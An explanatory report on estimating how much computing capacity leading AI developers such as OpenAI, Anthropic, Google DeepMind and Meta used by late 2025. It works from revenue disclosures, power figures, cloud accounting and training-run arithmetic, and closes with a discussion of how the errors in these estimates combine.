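CoreWeave (2026) reported that Customer A supplied 45% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, Customer B supplied 20%, and no other customer reached 10%. CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) gives revenue for the quarter as about $2.1 billion, so A was paying about $3.8 billion a year and B about $1.7 billion. Any other customer was paying less than $840 million a year, or $800 million if quarterly revenue is rounded to $2 billion. Epoch AI derives its ceiling for Meta this way. At the 2025 contract price of about $1.34 per H100e-hour, $800 million would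 rent about 68,000 H100e for a year.

The ceiling depends on Meta being neither A nor B. Customer A is very likely Microsoft, because A supplied 72% of revenue a year earlier and Microsoft has long been CoreWeave's dominant customer. Customer B is harder to identify, because both OpenAI and Meta had signed very large contracts, but OpenAI is the better guess. If B were Meta, it would already have been paying nearly three-quarters of the $2.3 billion annual average of its 2025 deal, which seems unlikely because CoreWeave's chief executive had said the capacity would come online during 2026.

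The same note shows that Customer C supplied less than 10% of revenue but owed 22% of CoreWeave's unpaid bills, more than B did. CoreWeave invoices some customers before it delivers the service, so C may have been a large customer whose capacity was only starting to come online. Meta would fit that description, but a smaller customer that was slow to pay could also explain the figures. CoreWeave warns that the letters may refer to different customers in different filings, so they are not a reliable way to follow a customer over time.

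The 10% threshold also becomes less informative as the seller grows. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, gives CoreWeave's revenue as $3.66 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a customer could spend almost $1.5 billion a year without appearing in the note.

Nvidia also says in its annual report, more vaguely, that an "AI research and deployment company" contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from companies that buy Nvidia's chips. OpenAI describes itself in exactly those words, so it is fairly safe to assume that Nvidia means OpenAI. The amount is less clear, because Nvidia doesn't say whether it reached 10% of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e, nearly all of them Nvidia's. That would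 be up to 13% of the total, which is consistent with a "meaningful amount", though the phrase could cover a much wider range of shares.

### Models sold through cloud partners

Many customers use Anthropic's or OpenAI's models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, and the two developers have accounted for these sales differently.

When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price as revenue (gross accounting). It pays for the compute and records the cloud company's commission as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20% share of sales of its models through Microsoft (net accounting), and Microsoft paid for the compute. Under these arrangements, if a customer spent $100 on each company's models, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and OpenAI would report $20. Anthropic's compute bill would include the cost of the chips serving Claude,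 but the cost of those serving OpenAI's models would appear only in Microsoft's accounts.

Epoch AI follows each company's own treatment when deciding whether to count these chips, and this choice produces the 10–25% range given earlier. For Anthropic, it started from a report that cloud companies received $360 million in commissions in 2025. Assuming they took 20–40% of each sale, it estimated sales of roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models for customers. Most of Anthropic's compute spending went on research and training, so Epoch AI concluded that these sales used only about 10% of Anthropic's compute.

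Anthropic's draft prospectus suggests a higher figure. 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, says that $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or 47%, came through Amazon's and Google's clouds. The share had been 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Reuters calculated commissions of about $351 million, so Epoch AI had the right total but assumed too high a rate. The cloud companies took only about 16 cents per dollar, and the sales were about twice as large as Epoch AI thought. If compute rises in proportion to sales, cloud-hosted Claude used about 20% of Anthropic's compute. (This may be too high if some of these sales were contracts that the cloud companies processed without running the model.)

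Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft used about 25% as much compute to run OpenAI's models as OpenAI itself had. A fair comparison of two developers has to include cloud-hosted models for both or for neither.

| What the estimate includes, end of 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever each company pays for | 1.74 million H100e | 1.19 million | 68% |
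| No cloud-hosted models | 1.74 million | 0.95–1.07 million | 55–62% |
| All cloud-hosted models | up to 2.18 million | 1.19 million | as low as 55% |

OpenAI's lead is wider when chips in partners' cloud services are counted for every company, or for none, than it is under the companies' own accounting. Including these chips gives a better idea of how much a developer's models are used, but a worse idea of what it could train, because it may be unable to move them to research.

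The accounting treatment has also caused a dispute about revenue. According to Reuters, OpenAI told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that the rules require gross accounting because it is the "principal" in these sales, meaning that it sets the prices and is responsible for the service. Anthropic can be right about this without having operational control over the chips. OpenAI's records have become even less informative because, since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received no share of Microsoft's sales of its models. Its revenue therefore no longer reflects the compute used to serve those sales.

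### Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab

Chips that a company uses internally are harder still to assign, because no customer pays a bill. For Google, Epoch AI splits the fleet in two and estimates DeepMind's share of each part:

> DeepMind's share = cloud share × DeepMind's share of cloud + internal share × DeepMind's share of internal

Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that half counts as DeepMind's, because Google Cloud sells DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses. Epoch AI's median estimates are that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the half Google used internally. That puts DeepMind's share at 46% of Google's running chips (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%), with a range from about one-third to two-thirds.

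The 35% comes mostly from a comparison with competitors. Google Cloud had perhaps 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Google probably sold less AI to businesses than either OpenAI or Anthropic did, and Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e to serve all its customers. Business use of Gemini therefore probably took less than half of Google Cloud's compute.

The main financial evidence for the internal half is an expense line called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.76 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, says it mainly reflects shared AI research and development. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, about $8 billion of it on compute, and had roughly 900,000 H100e for that work. Google's chips cost it less, so DeepMind could plausibly have had about a million H100e for research alone. That would be more than half of Google's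 internal compute, not counting the chips that run Gemini for consumers.

This is weak evidence. The expense line also covers legal costs, human resources and philanthropy, and nobody outside Google knows how much of the rest pays for chips rather than staff. Google also hasn't said whether its 50–50 split refers to power, money or computing speed. The split is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepMind's training and research took about 40% of all Google's compute, because that would use four-fifths of the internal half and leave very little for consumer Gemini, search, advertising, maps and everything else.

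The uncertainty is large enough to change the ranking of developers. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running, so DeepMind would have matched OpenAI's 1.74 million if it used 51% of Google's capacity. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's share extends well above and below 51%.

Meta splits its chips between its AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), and the recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's median estimate is that MSL had 52% of Meta's 1.72 million running H100e at the end of 2025, with a range of 33–81%. Epoch AI also attributes to MSL all of Meta's rented cloud capacity, about 91,000 H100e, which brings the lab's total to about 1 million.

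Meta's most specific statement, made in early 2025, was that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its "core business", which includes recommender systems, rather than to generative AI. This doesn't establish how much of Meta's AI spending was for generative AI, because core business also includes spending unrelated to AI. Suppose that 70% of capital expenditure was for AI and that core business received 51% of the total. The 30% that was not for AI would all be core business, leaving 21% for recommender systems. Generative AI would then get the other 49% of the total, or 70% of the AI spending. Meta's statement is also compatible with a far smaller share for generative AI.

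The other evidence is mostly from analysts. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute that Meta added in 2025 to MSL, and commentators on a podcast guessed in mid-2025 that recommender systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta built for training its leading models in late 2024 suggests a minimum share of around 15% at that time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later promised MSL "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but turning that into an estimate would require knowing how many researchers he meant. Epoch AI calls its range for MSL rough and "vibe-sy". About half is a reasonable guess for both labs, though someone with very little information would probably guess the same.

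### The leading developers' share of the world's compute

The median estimates for the five developers with the most compute add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. The last column is based on the assumption that 16 million H100e were running worldwide.

| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
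| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% |
| Total | 6.14 million | | 38% |

The 16 million comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which starts from about 20 million H100e sold and assumes that chips take one quarter to enter service. If they took two quarters, only about 12 million would have been running. Dividing 6.14 million by 12 million gives 51%, but this overstates the share, because a longer delay would also reduce the number of chips running at Google and Meta. Adjusting for that lowers the five developers' total to about 5.7 million, just under half of the 12 million.

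Epoch AI also concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute. It estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%, and says that including the chips cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might add up to 5 percentage points. That could push the total for all five past half if the deployment lag were long.

This result is different from the share of the world's AI compute that the five largest owners hold, which is 71%. Those owners rent out much of their compute or use it for other products. Epoch AI does not fully break down the compute that the leading developers don't use, but it lists likely users, including smaller developers of language models, companies running models that anyone can download, and people working on recommender systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics.

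The leading developers' share has probably risen since. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic has taken over chips that SpaceX used to keep for itself. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. Chip makers' sales would then limit estimates of the two companies' compute much more tightly, because unidentified users would hold a much smaller part of the total.

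## From capacity to the compute of a training run

The last conversion, from the chips a developer uses to the compute of one training run, is the weakest because a developer's accounts usually give only the total bill, which covers many things besides that run.

### The formula

> training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

The first term counts only the chips used for the run, not the developer's whole fleet. The last term is the length of the run in seconds, which is about 7.8 million for a 90-day run. A researcher who knows the total GPU-hours doesn't need to know the number of chips and the duration separately.

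Peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its peak on the less precise 8-bit numbers. Developers have mostly trained in 16-bit, and the utilisation figures they publish usually refer to the 16-bit peak. H100e is based on the 8-bit peak, so it is easy to mix the two. Multiplying a fleet in H100e by the 8-bit speed and then by a 16-bit utilisation figure doubles the estimate.

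Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and because a fault in one server can stop thousands of others. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a useful benchmark for a large, well-managed training run. Meta reported using about 30.8 million GPU-hours and 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it, which works out at 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak. At that rate, an H100 performs about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP an hour, roughly a sixth of its 8-bit peak.

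The type of training also matters. In their analysis of final training runs, Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and for fine-tuning on example answers. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and learns from the attempts that score well. Generating those attempts is inference, which uses the chips less efficiently. Their main text gives 5–20% and their appendix 1–10%, so this input is very uncertain.

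### DeepSeek-V3, a run with known inputs

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections between chips. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which is just under two months on that many chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and all later training took only 5,000.

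The number of operations can be estimated without knowing anything about the chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable internal numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Comparing this with what the chips could have done gives the utilisation:

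> 2.788 million hours × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the 16-bit peak
>
> 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> = 33%

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, and the same run had a utilisation of only 17% when measured against the H100's 8-bit peak. Both percentages are correct, but each can be used only with the peak speed it was calculated from.

Someone who knew the GPU-hours but not the size of the model would have had to guess the utilisation. Denain and Wu's range of 15–35% would have given between 1.5 and 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, an uncertainty of more than a factor of two from that guess alone. The true figure is near the top of the range.

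DeepSeek also multiplied the GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and got $5.576 million. It stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and the figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of hardware. A complete Hopper server cost roughly $34,000 per GPU, so 2,048 chips would have cost about $70 million, and SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total. Many commentators nevertheless took $5.576 million to be the whole cost of a model that rivalled the best American ones, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day in January 2025 as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips.

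The $5.576 million is a reasonable price for repeating the final run on rented chips, if one already knows exactly what to run. It is of very little use for estimating what DeepSeek had to spend to reach that point. No such payment would appear in any accounts, because DeepSeek wasn't renting the chips.

### How developers divide their spending

The best evidence on how a leading developer divides its compute is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost amortised (spread in the accounts) over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual research spending $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

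These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Total compute spending of nearly $7 billion is plausible for a company that had $3.7 billion of revenue and was losing a lot of money.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. The middle of each range gives about 185 million GPU-hours, or $390 million at a little over $2 an hour. The final runs cost about $500 million in total, so the estimate for OpenAI depends heavily on this one model.

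Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong. They matched each company's spending to the models it released about one quarter later.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
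| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

Most of the R&D money in all three companies went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The exact shares spent on final training runs are less certain. If OpenAI had amortised its research over three years instead of two, its share would be 8%. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video model Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers mainly outside computing services and leaves out hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12%.

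Companies behind the frontier may have higher shares, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. If DeepSeek had the same range of shares, its $5.576 million run would imply $25 million to $58 million of R&D compute. This is only a rough illustration, because the shares cover all of a company's released models, not just one.

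These are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP. Experiments fail, need debugging, and leave chips idle between jobs, whereas engineers work hard to keep a final run going. If final runs took 10% of the money and reached 35% utilisation, while everything else averaged 20%, the final runs would perform about 16% of the FLOP.

By 2025, OpenAI's spending on inference had risen to match the $8 billion it spent on R&D compute, so R&D made up only half of its total compute spending. Even so, by Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had more than twice as much capacity for R&D alone as it had in its entire fleet a year earlier.

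Epoch AI judges that GPT-5, the flagship model OpenAI released in August 2025, took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had, although experiments probably made its total development compute higher. OpenAI had found better returns in post-training, the stages after pre-training, and scaling those up further would have taken longer than it wanted to wait. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline.

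Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. At 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, that would cost a little over $100 million, or between 1% and 2% of R&D compute spending in 2025. GPT-4.5 took about 8% of the 2024 spending. A researcher who applied the 2024 share to the 2025 budget would have expected a run costing about $640 million, roughly six times the estimated cost.

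OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, but there is no public figure for how much of that is for R&D. If R&D's share were still half, it would be $25 billion, five times as much as in 2024.

Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute expense gives some idea of how it divides compute between serving customers and other uses, mainly R&D. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Tully, it had 67 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. If it charged customers at least what it cost to serve them, a third or more of that spending must have gone to other uses. In the second quarter of 2026 it had $2.08 of revenue per dollar, so the same assumption no longer sets a minimum for other uses. If the cost of serving customers is between 20% and 60% of revenue, serving them accounted for at least 41% of that quarter's compute spending and possibly nearly all of it.

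The ratio then fell to 1.72 in the third quarter. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Anthropic attributed the fall mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. SpaceX appears to have received about $1.68 billion a month from Anthropic, which comes to almost exactly $5 billion over three months. Sacra's revenue figures imply a total compute bill of around $10 billion for the quarter, so the short-term compute made up about half of the spending. It must have provided much less than half of the chips, because Anthropic was paying more for each one. Even a complete breakdown of spending by purpose would therefore not show how the compute was divided unless it also showed which chips were used for each purpose.

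### Capacity as a ceiling

Without knowing the split, a researcher can still ask how large a training run a developer could have carried out. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024, based on the electrical power OpenAI disclosed, is 384,000 H100e. If half of that worked on a single run for 90 days at 35% of the 16-bit peak:

> 192,000 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.35 × 7.776 million = 5.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

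This is roughly eight times the estimate for GPT-5. Over the same 90 days, GPT-5's final run would have needed only about 25,000 H100s, or 6% of the fleet. OpenAI's fleet was growing quickly and was larger by the time it trained GPT-5, so a ceiling for mid-2025 would have been even further above the actual run.

The calculation assumes that the chips could all work together, that the fleet stayed the same size throughout, and that OpenAI was willing to divert half of it from customers and other research. Changing one input at a time gives quite different ceilings.

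| Change to the calculation | Largest run |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Fleet of 276,000 H100e, the low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Fleet of 485,000 H100e, the high end | 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 15% utilisation | 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 165 days | 9.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 8-bit training at 35% of the 8-bit peak | 1.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

None of these is a strict physical limit. The whole fleet running at its full 16-bit speed for a year would perform 1.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, but no developer could do that. A useful ceiling therefore has to include some judgement about what a developer would plausibly do.

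The estimates for GPT-4.5 suggest that half the fleet is a reasonable upper limit. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's fleet at about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, so with steady growth it would have had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when it was probably training GPT-4.5. The estimated training cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s would have been 20% to 50% of that fleet. At 35% utilisation, the middle of Epoch AI's ranges gives about 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a little under half of the 5.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> ceiling. The method was therefore off by a factor of about two for GPT-4.5 and by a factor of eight or more for the next year's flagship model.

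A ceiling is more informative when it is low. If a company's entire fleet could not have performed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year, the company did not train a model with that much compute on its own chips that year. For the largest developers, the ceiling is so far above the compute used to train most of their models that it rules out very little.

### What the accounts leave out

A bill for a million chips looks the same whether they all train one model, train many small ones or answer customers' questions. Epoch AI calculates that 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Some of the chips may also be idle. Epoch AI counts capacity as "used" if it is available to the developer, and doesn't estimate how much of it sits idle.

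Knowing which company supplied the computing is of limited help in working out what it was used for. Cape Fear Advisors describes leaked accounts in which OpenAI's costs for 2025 came to $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft. Microsoft received about 81% of the cost of revenue, the part of the accounts that covers serving customers, but it also supplied computing for research. According to Forlini's report on its prospectus, Anthropic has software that assigns work to different chips at different cloud companies, so the same rented chips may be used for different jobs from one week to the next. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) object that the filing doesn't disclose how much Anthropic pays each of its main cloud partners. They want the SEC to ask for these figures, which would help to locate the chips but wouldn't show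 what they were used for.

Even a cluster that a company builds specifically for training may be a poor guide to the size of its runs. The largest run that Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, although Meta's training cluster had 100,000. Assuming that the run used the whole cluster would have overstated the number of chips by about a factor of three. A count of released models would have missed the run, because Meta never released Behemoth.

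Conversely, an estimate based on a developer's largest site can be too low, because a run can be split across sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, and a second site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also used, had about 200,000. Running for 90 days at 35% utilisation, Indiana alone could have performed about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and both sites together about 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Leases and cloud bills can show that Anthropic had access to both sites, but not whether it used them to train the same model.

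Reinforcement learning makes it harder to convert chip-hours to FLOP because it takes many more hours for the same number of operations. Suppose it makes up 20% of a run's FLOP and reaches 10% utilisation, while the rest of the run reaches 35%. Reinforcement learning would then take nearly half of the chip-hours, and average utilisation would drop to 23%. A researcher who assumed 35% throughout would overestimate the run's compute by 50%. The 20% is a guess. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took from 1% to 30% of the compute used for the underlying model.

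The estimate for a training run also depends on whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. A developer may run one model for weeks to write the training material for another. Denain and Wu count that work as R&D but not as part of the final run, and including it would give a larger total from the same bill. Some of the work may not be on the developer's bill because it ran on another company's chips. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Anthropic was paying for the chips that generated those answers, so their compute would count towards Anthropic's inference and not appear in MiniMax's compute spending.

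## How accurate the estimates are

No leading AI developer publishes a full count of its chips, so researchers can't check their estimates against the true number. The best substitute is to estimate the same fleet from two kinds of record and compare the results. OpenAI suits this test because figures exist for both its spending and its electrical power in two consecutive years.

### OpenAI's fleet, estimated twice

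OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It disclosed that it was using 0.6 gigawatts of power at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI built one model from the spending figures and another from the power figures.

| Date | H100e from spending (90% interval) | H100e from power (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) |
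| End of 2025 | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |

The power model assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as the chips Nvidia had sold shortly before, allowing time for installation. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 watts each. If OpenAI then added 100 megawatts, the model assigns 60 megawatts to H100s and 40 to A100s, and converts each part to H100e.

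Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI disclosed its power for the exact dates being estimated. The spending model requires converting annual totals into a rate for one day in December and then guessing the price, so its intervals are wider, especially for 2024, when the top of the range is 2.6 times the bottom.

The power model also has a weakness, because OpenAI didn't specify whether it meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because facility power would imply a fleet of just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

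The two medians for the end of 2025 differ by only 6%, which is partly luck. If the intervals are about right and the two models' errors are unrelated, the medians should differ by more than about 20% half the time.

The 32% gap at the end of 2024 is also within the stated uncertainty, and the error is more likely to be in the spending model. Steady growth between the two annual totals implies that OpenAI was spending at a rate of $10.2 billion a year that December. If that rented only the 384,000 H100e estimated from power, OpenAI was paying about $3.03 per H100e-hour. New one-year rentals cost less than that by 2024, but they had cost about $3 in 2023, when OpenAI may have signed some of its contracts. The spending rate could also be too high. OpenAI's power grew 3.2-fold during 2025 while its annual spending grew only 2.4-fold, so growth in spending may have sped up during the year, from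 a lower starting point. Rounding explains less of the gap, because if the 0.6 gigawatts was really 0.65, the power estimate would rise by about 32,000 H100e, a quarter of the gap.

### Anthropic's spending and power don't match

The same comparison works less well for Anthropic. According to the leaked figures, Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. But OpenAI estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of the year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI suggests this could be because Anthropic's growth came late in the year, its chips were cheaper, they delivered less compute per watt, or the two figures cover different things.

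Newer evidence lets us estimate roughly how large these are. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, citing Reuters' account of the draft prospectus, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for 2025 at $7.33 billion. EconoTimes reported $2.33 billion for the first half, which leaves $5.0 billion for the second. If spending then rose steadily to $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's rate at the end of December was about $12.5 billion a year. OpenAI's rate was about $24.4 billion a year if its spending kept growing at the average pace.

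| Measure | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Leaked spending for 2025 | 42% |
| The same, with Anthropic's figure from the draft prospectus | 45% |
| Spending rate at the end of 2025 | 51% |
| Estimated H100e at the end of 2025 | 68% |
| Power at the end of 2025 | 74% |

Late growth therefore explains only a small part of the gap. Lower efficiency explains the difference between 74% and 68%, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which probably made up about half of Anthropic's fleet by power, provide less compute per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. The rest of the gap, from 51% to 68%, would require Anthropic to pay about 25% less per H100e-hour than OpenAI. That is plausible if, say, 60% of its fleet was custom chips that cost 40% less. If OpenAI's spending was already accelerating towards the $50 billion it planned for 2026, its spending rate in December was higher, and Anthropic's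 discount would have to be about a third.

The official total also fits Anthropic's own estimated fleet better than the leaked total does. Dividing $12.5 billion a year among 1.19 million H100e gives $1.20 per H100e-hour, at the bottom of the range of 2025 contract prices. The leaked total implied a price below that range.

The 1.4 gigawatts could still have been facility power. In that case, dividing it by a typical overhead of 1.2 would leave 1.17 gigawatts for computing, or about 1.0 million H100e at an average price of $1.41 an hour. That price is just as plausible, so the accounts aren't enough to determine which kind of power OpenAI meant.

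Counts of Trainium2 chips help somewhat in choosing between the two readings. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi held about a million of them at the end of 2025, and Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using over a million. A million would draw about 870 megawatts of IT power. If Anthropic already had that many in December, the lower reading would leave only 300 megawatts for all its Nvidia chips and Google TPUs, and the higher one about 530. The higher reading seems somewhat more likely, given how much Anthropic also rents from Google.

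### How errors combine

This section expresses errors as factors. A factor of 1.28 means the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by 1.28 and the estimate multiplied by 1.28. The factors cover 90% intervals unless stated otherwise.

An estimate from a cloud bill divides a spending rate by a price. If the two errors, with factors a and b, are independent, it is unlikely that both are at their worst and push the result in the same direction. Their logarithms therefore combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

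> combined factor = exp(√((ln a)² + (ln b)²))

For Anthropic at the end of 2024, the factor is about 1.28 for the spending rate and 1.29 for the price. The formula combines these into 1.43, which is less than their product of 1.65. Dividing and multiplying the median of 209,000 H100e by 1.43 gives a range of 146,000 to 299,000, almost the same as the 145,000 to 298,000 that Epoch AI got by drawing thousands of random inputs.

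Improving only one input has a limited effect on accuracy. If official accounts cut the error in the spending rate to a factor of 1.1, the combined error would fall only to a factor of 1.31, because the price would be as uncertain as before.

In the Google DeepMind estimate, one input is much less certain than the others. The factor is 1.17 for Google's total fleet, 1.26 for the share of chips that were running, and 1.45 for DeepMind's share of those. Together they give 1.59, which again matches the published interval. DeepMind's share contributes more than 60% of the variance (the square of the spread, which adds across inputs). Halving the error in Google's total fleet would reduce the combined factor only from 1.59 to 1.56, so better data on chip sales would hardly improve this estimate.

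The formula doesn't apply to correlated errors. Epoch AI assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the figures for Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 spending, since the same publication reported both and may have used the same definition. Correlated errors can also cancel. If a bill includes storage and other services, the spending figure is too high for counting chips alone, but dividing it by a price that also includes those services gives roughly the right answer.

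### The largest sources of error

The table ranks the methods' errors, using Epoch AI's published intervals where available. Rows marked "one case" give the error in a single example from earlier sections, so they show how large an error can be but don't establish the typical error.

| Source of error | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring one training run from a whole fleet | 8 or more | one case: GPT-5 |
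| Using last year's rental price in a rising market | 3 or more | one case: Google's contract with SpaceX |
| Inferring megawatts from another project's debt | 1.7 | one case: Meridian Arc |
| A laboratory's share of its parent's chips | 1.4–1.6 | DeepMind and Meta's lab |
| A rival's estimate of a developer's power | 1.4 | Anthropic, end of 2025 |
| Rental price when the market is fairly stable | 1.3 | Anthropic, end of 2024 |
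| Spending rate on a given date | 1.3 | Anthropic, end of 2024 |
| Delay between sale and use | 1.2–1.3 | Meta and Google |
| Total chips a large company owns | 1.2 | Meta and Google |
| Mix of chips within a known amount of power | 1.1 | Trainium2 share between 20% and 80% |
| Rounding of disclosed power | 1.02–1.06 | OpenAI |

Many of the errors in the table are between 20% and 40%, so most estimates of a developer's fleet are uncertain by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6. SpaceXAI is the exception: the estimate of its fleet at the end of 2025 is uncertain by a factor of only 1.16, because SpaceX had disclosed most of the chip counts and had not yet rented any capacity to others.

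### Bias

Random errors tend to average out over many companies and years, but a bias pushes every estimate in the same direction. The intervals above account for a bias only if the researcher thought of it.

Leaked figures may be unreliable because whoever leaks a document chooses what to reveal, but Anthropic's leaked spending figures are close to those from other sources. Dina reports that the 2025 expense was three times the 2024 figure, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024, compared with the leaked $2.5 billion. The leaked figure for 2025 was 7% below the one in the draft prospectus. These are only two figures from one company, but they suggest that Epoch AI's 20% allowance for such errors is large enough.

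OpenAI's memo about Anthropic is more suspect because OpenAI was trying to impress investors with its lead, which would give it a reason to understate Anthropic's power. Correcting for such a bias would raise the 1.4-gigawatt figure and widen the mismatch with spending. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI really was well ahead, since it had raised about 50% more money than Anthropic during 2025.

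When companies announce their own deals, they usually give the largest number they can defend. Anthropic's April agreement with Amazon was for "up to" 5 gigawatts, but according to the same announcement, only about 1 gigawatt of new and existing types of Trainium was expected to come online by the end of 2026. A researcher who enters the headline figure as current capacity will make an error far larger than any interval in the table allows.

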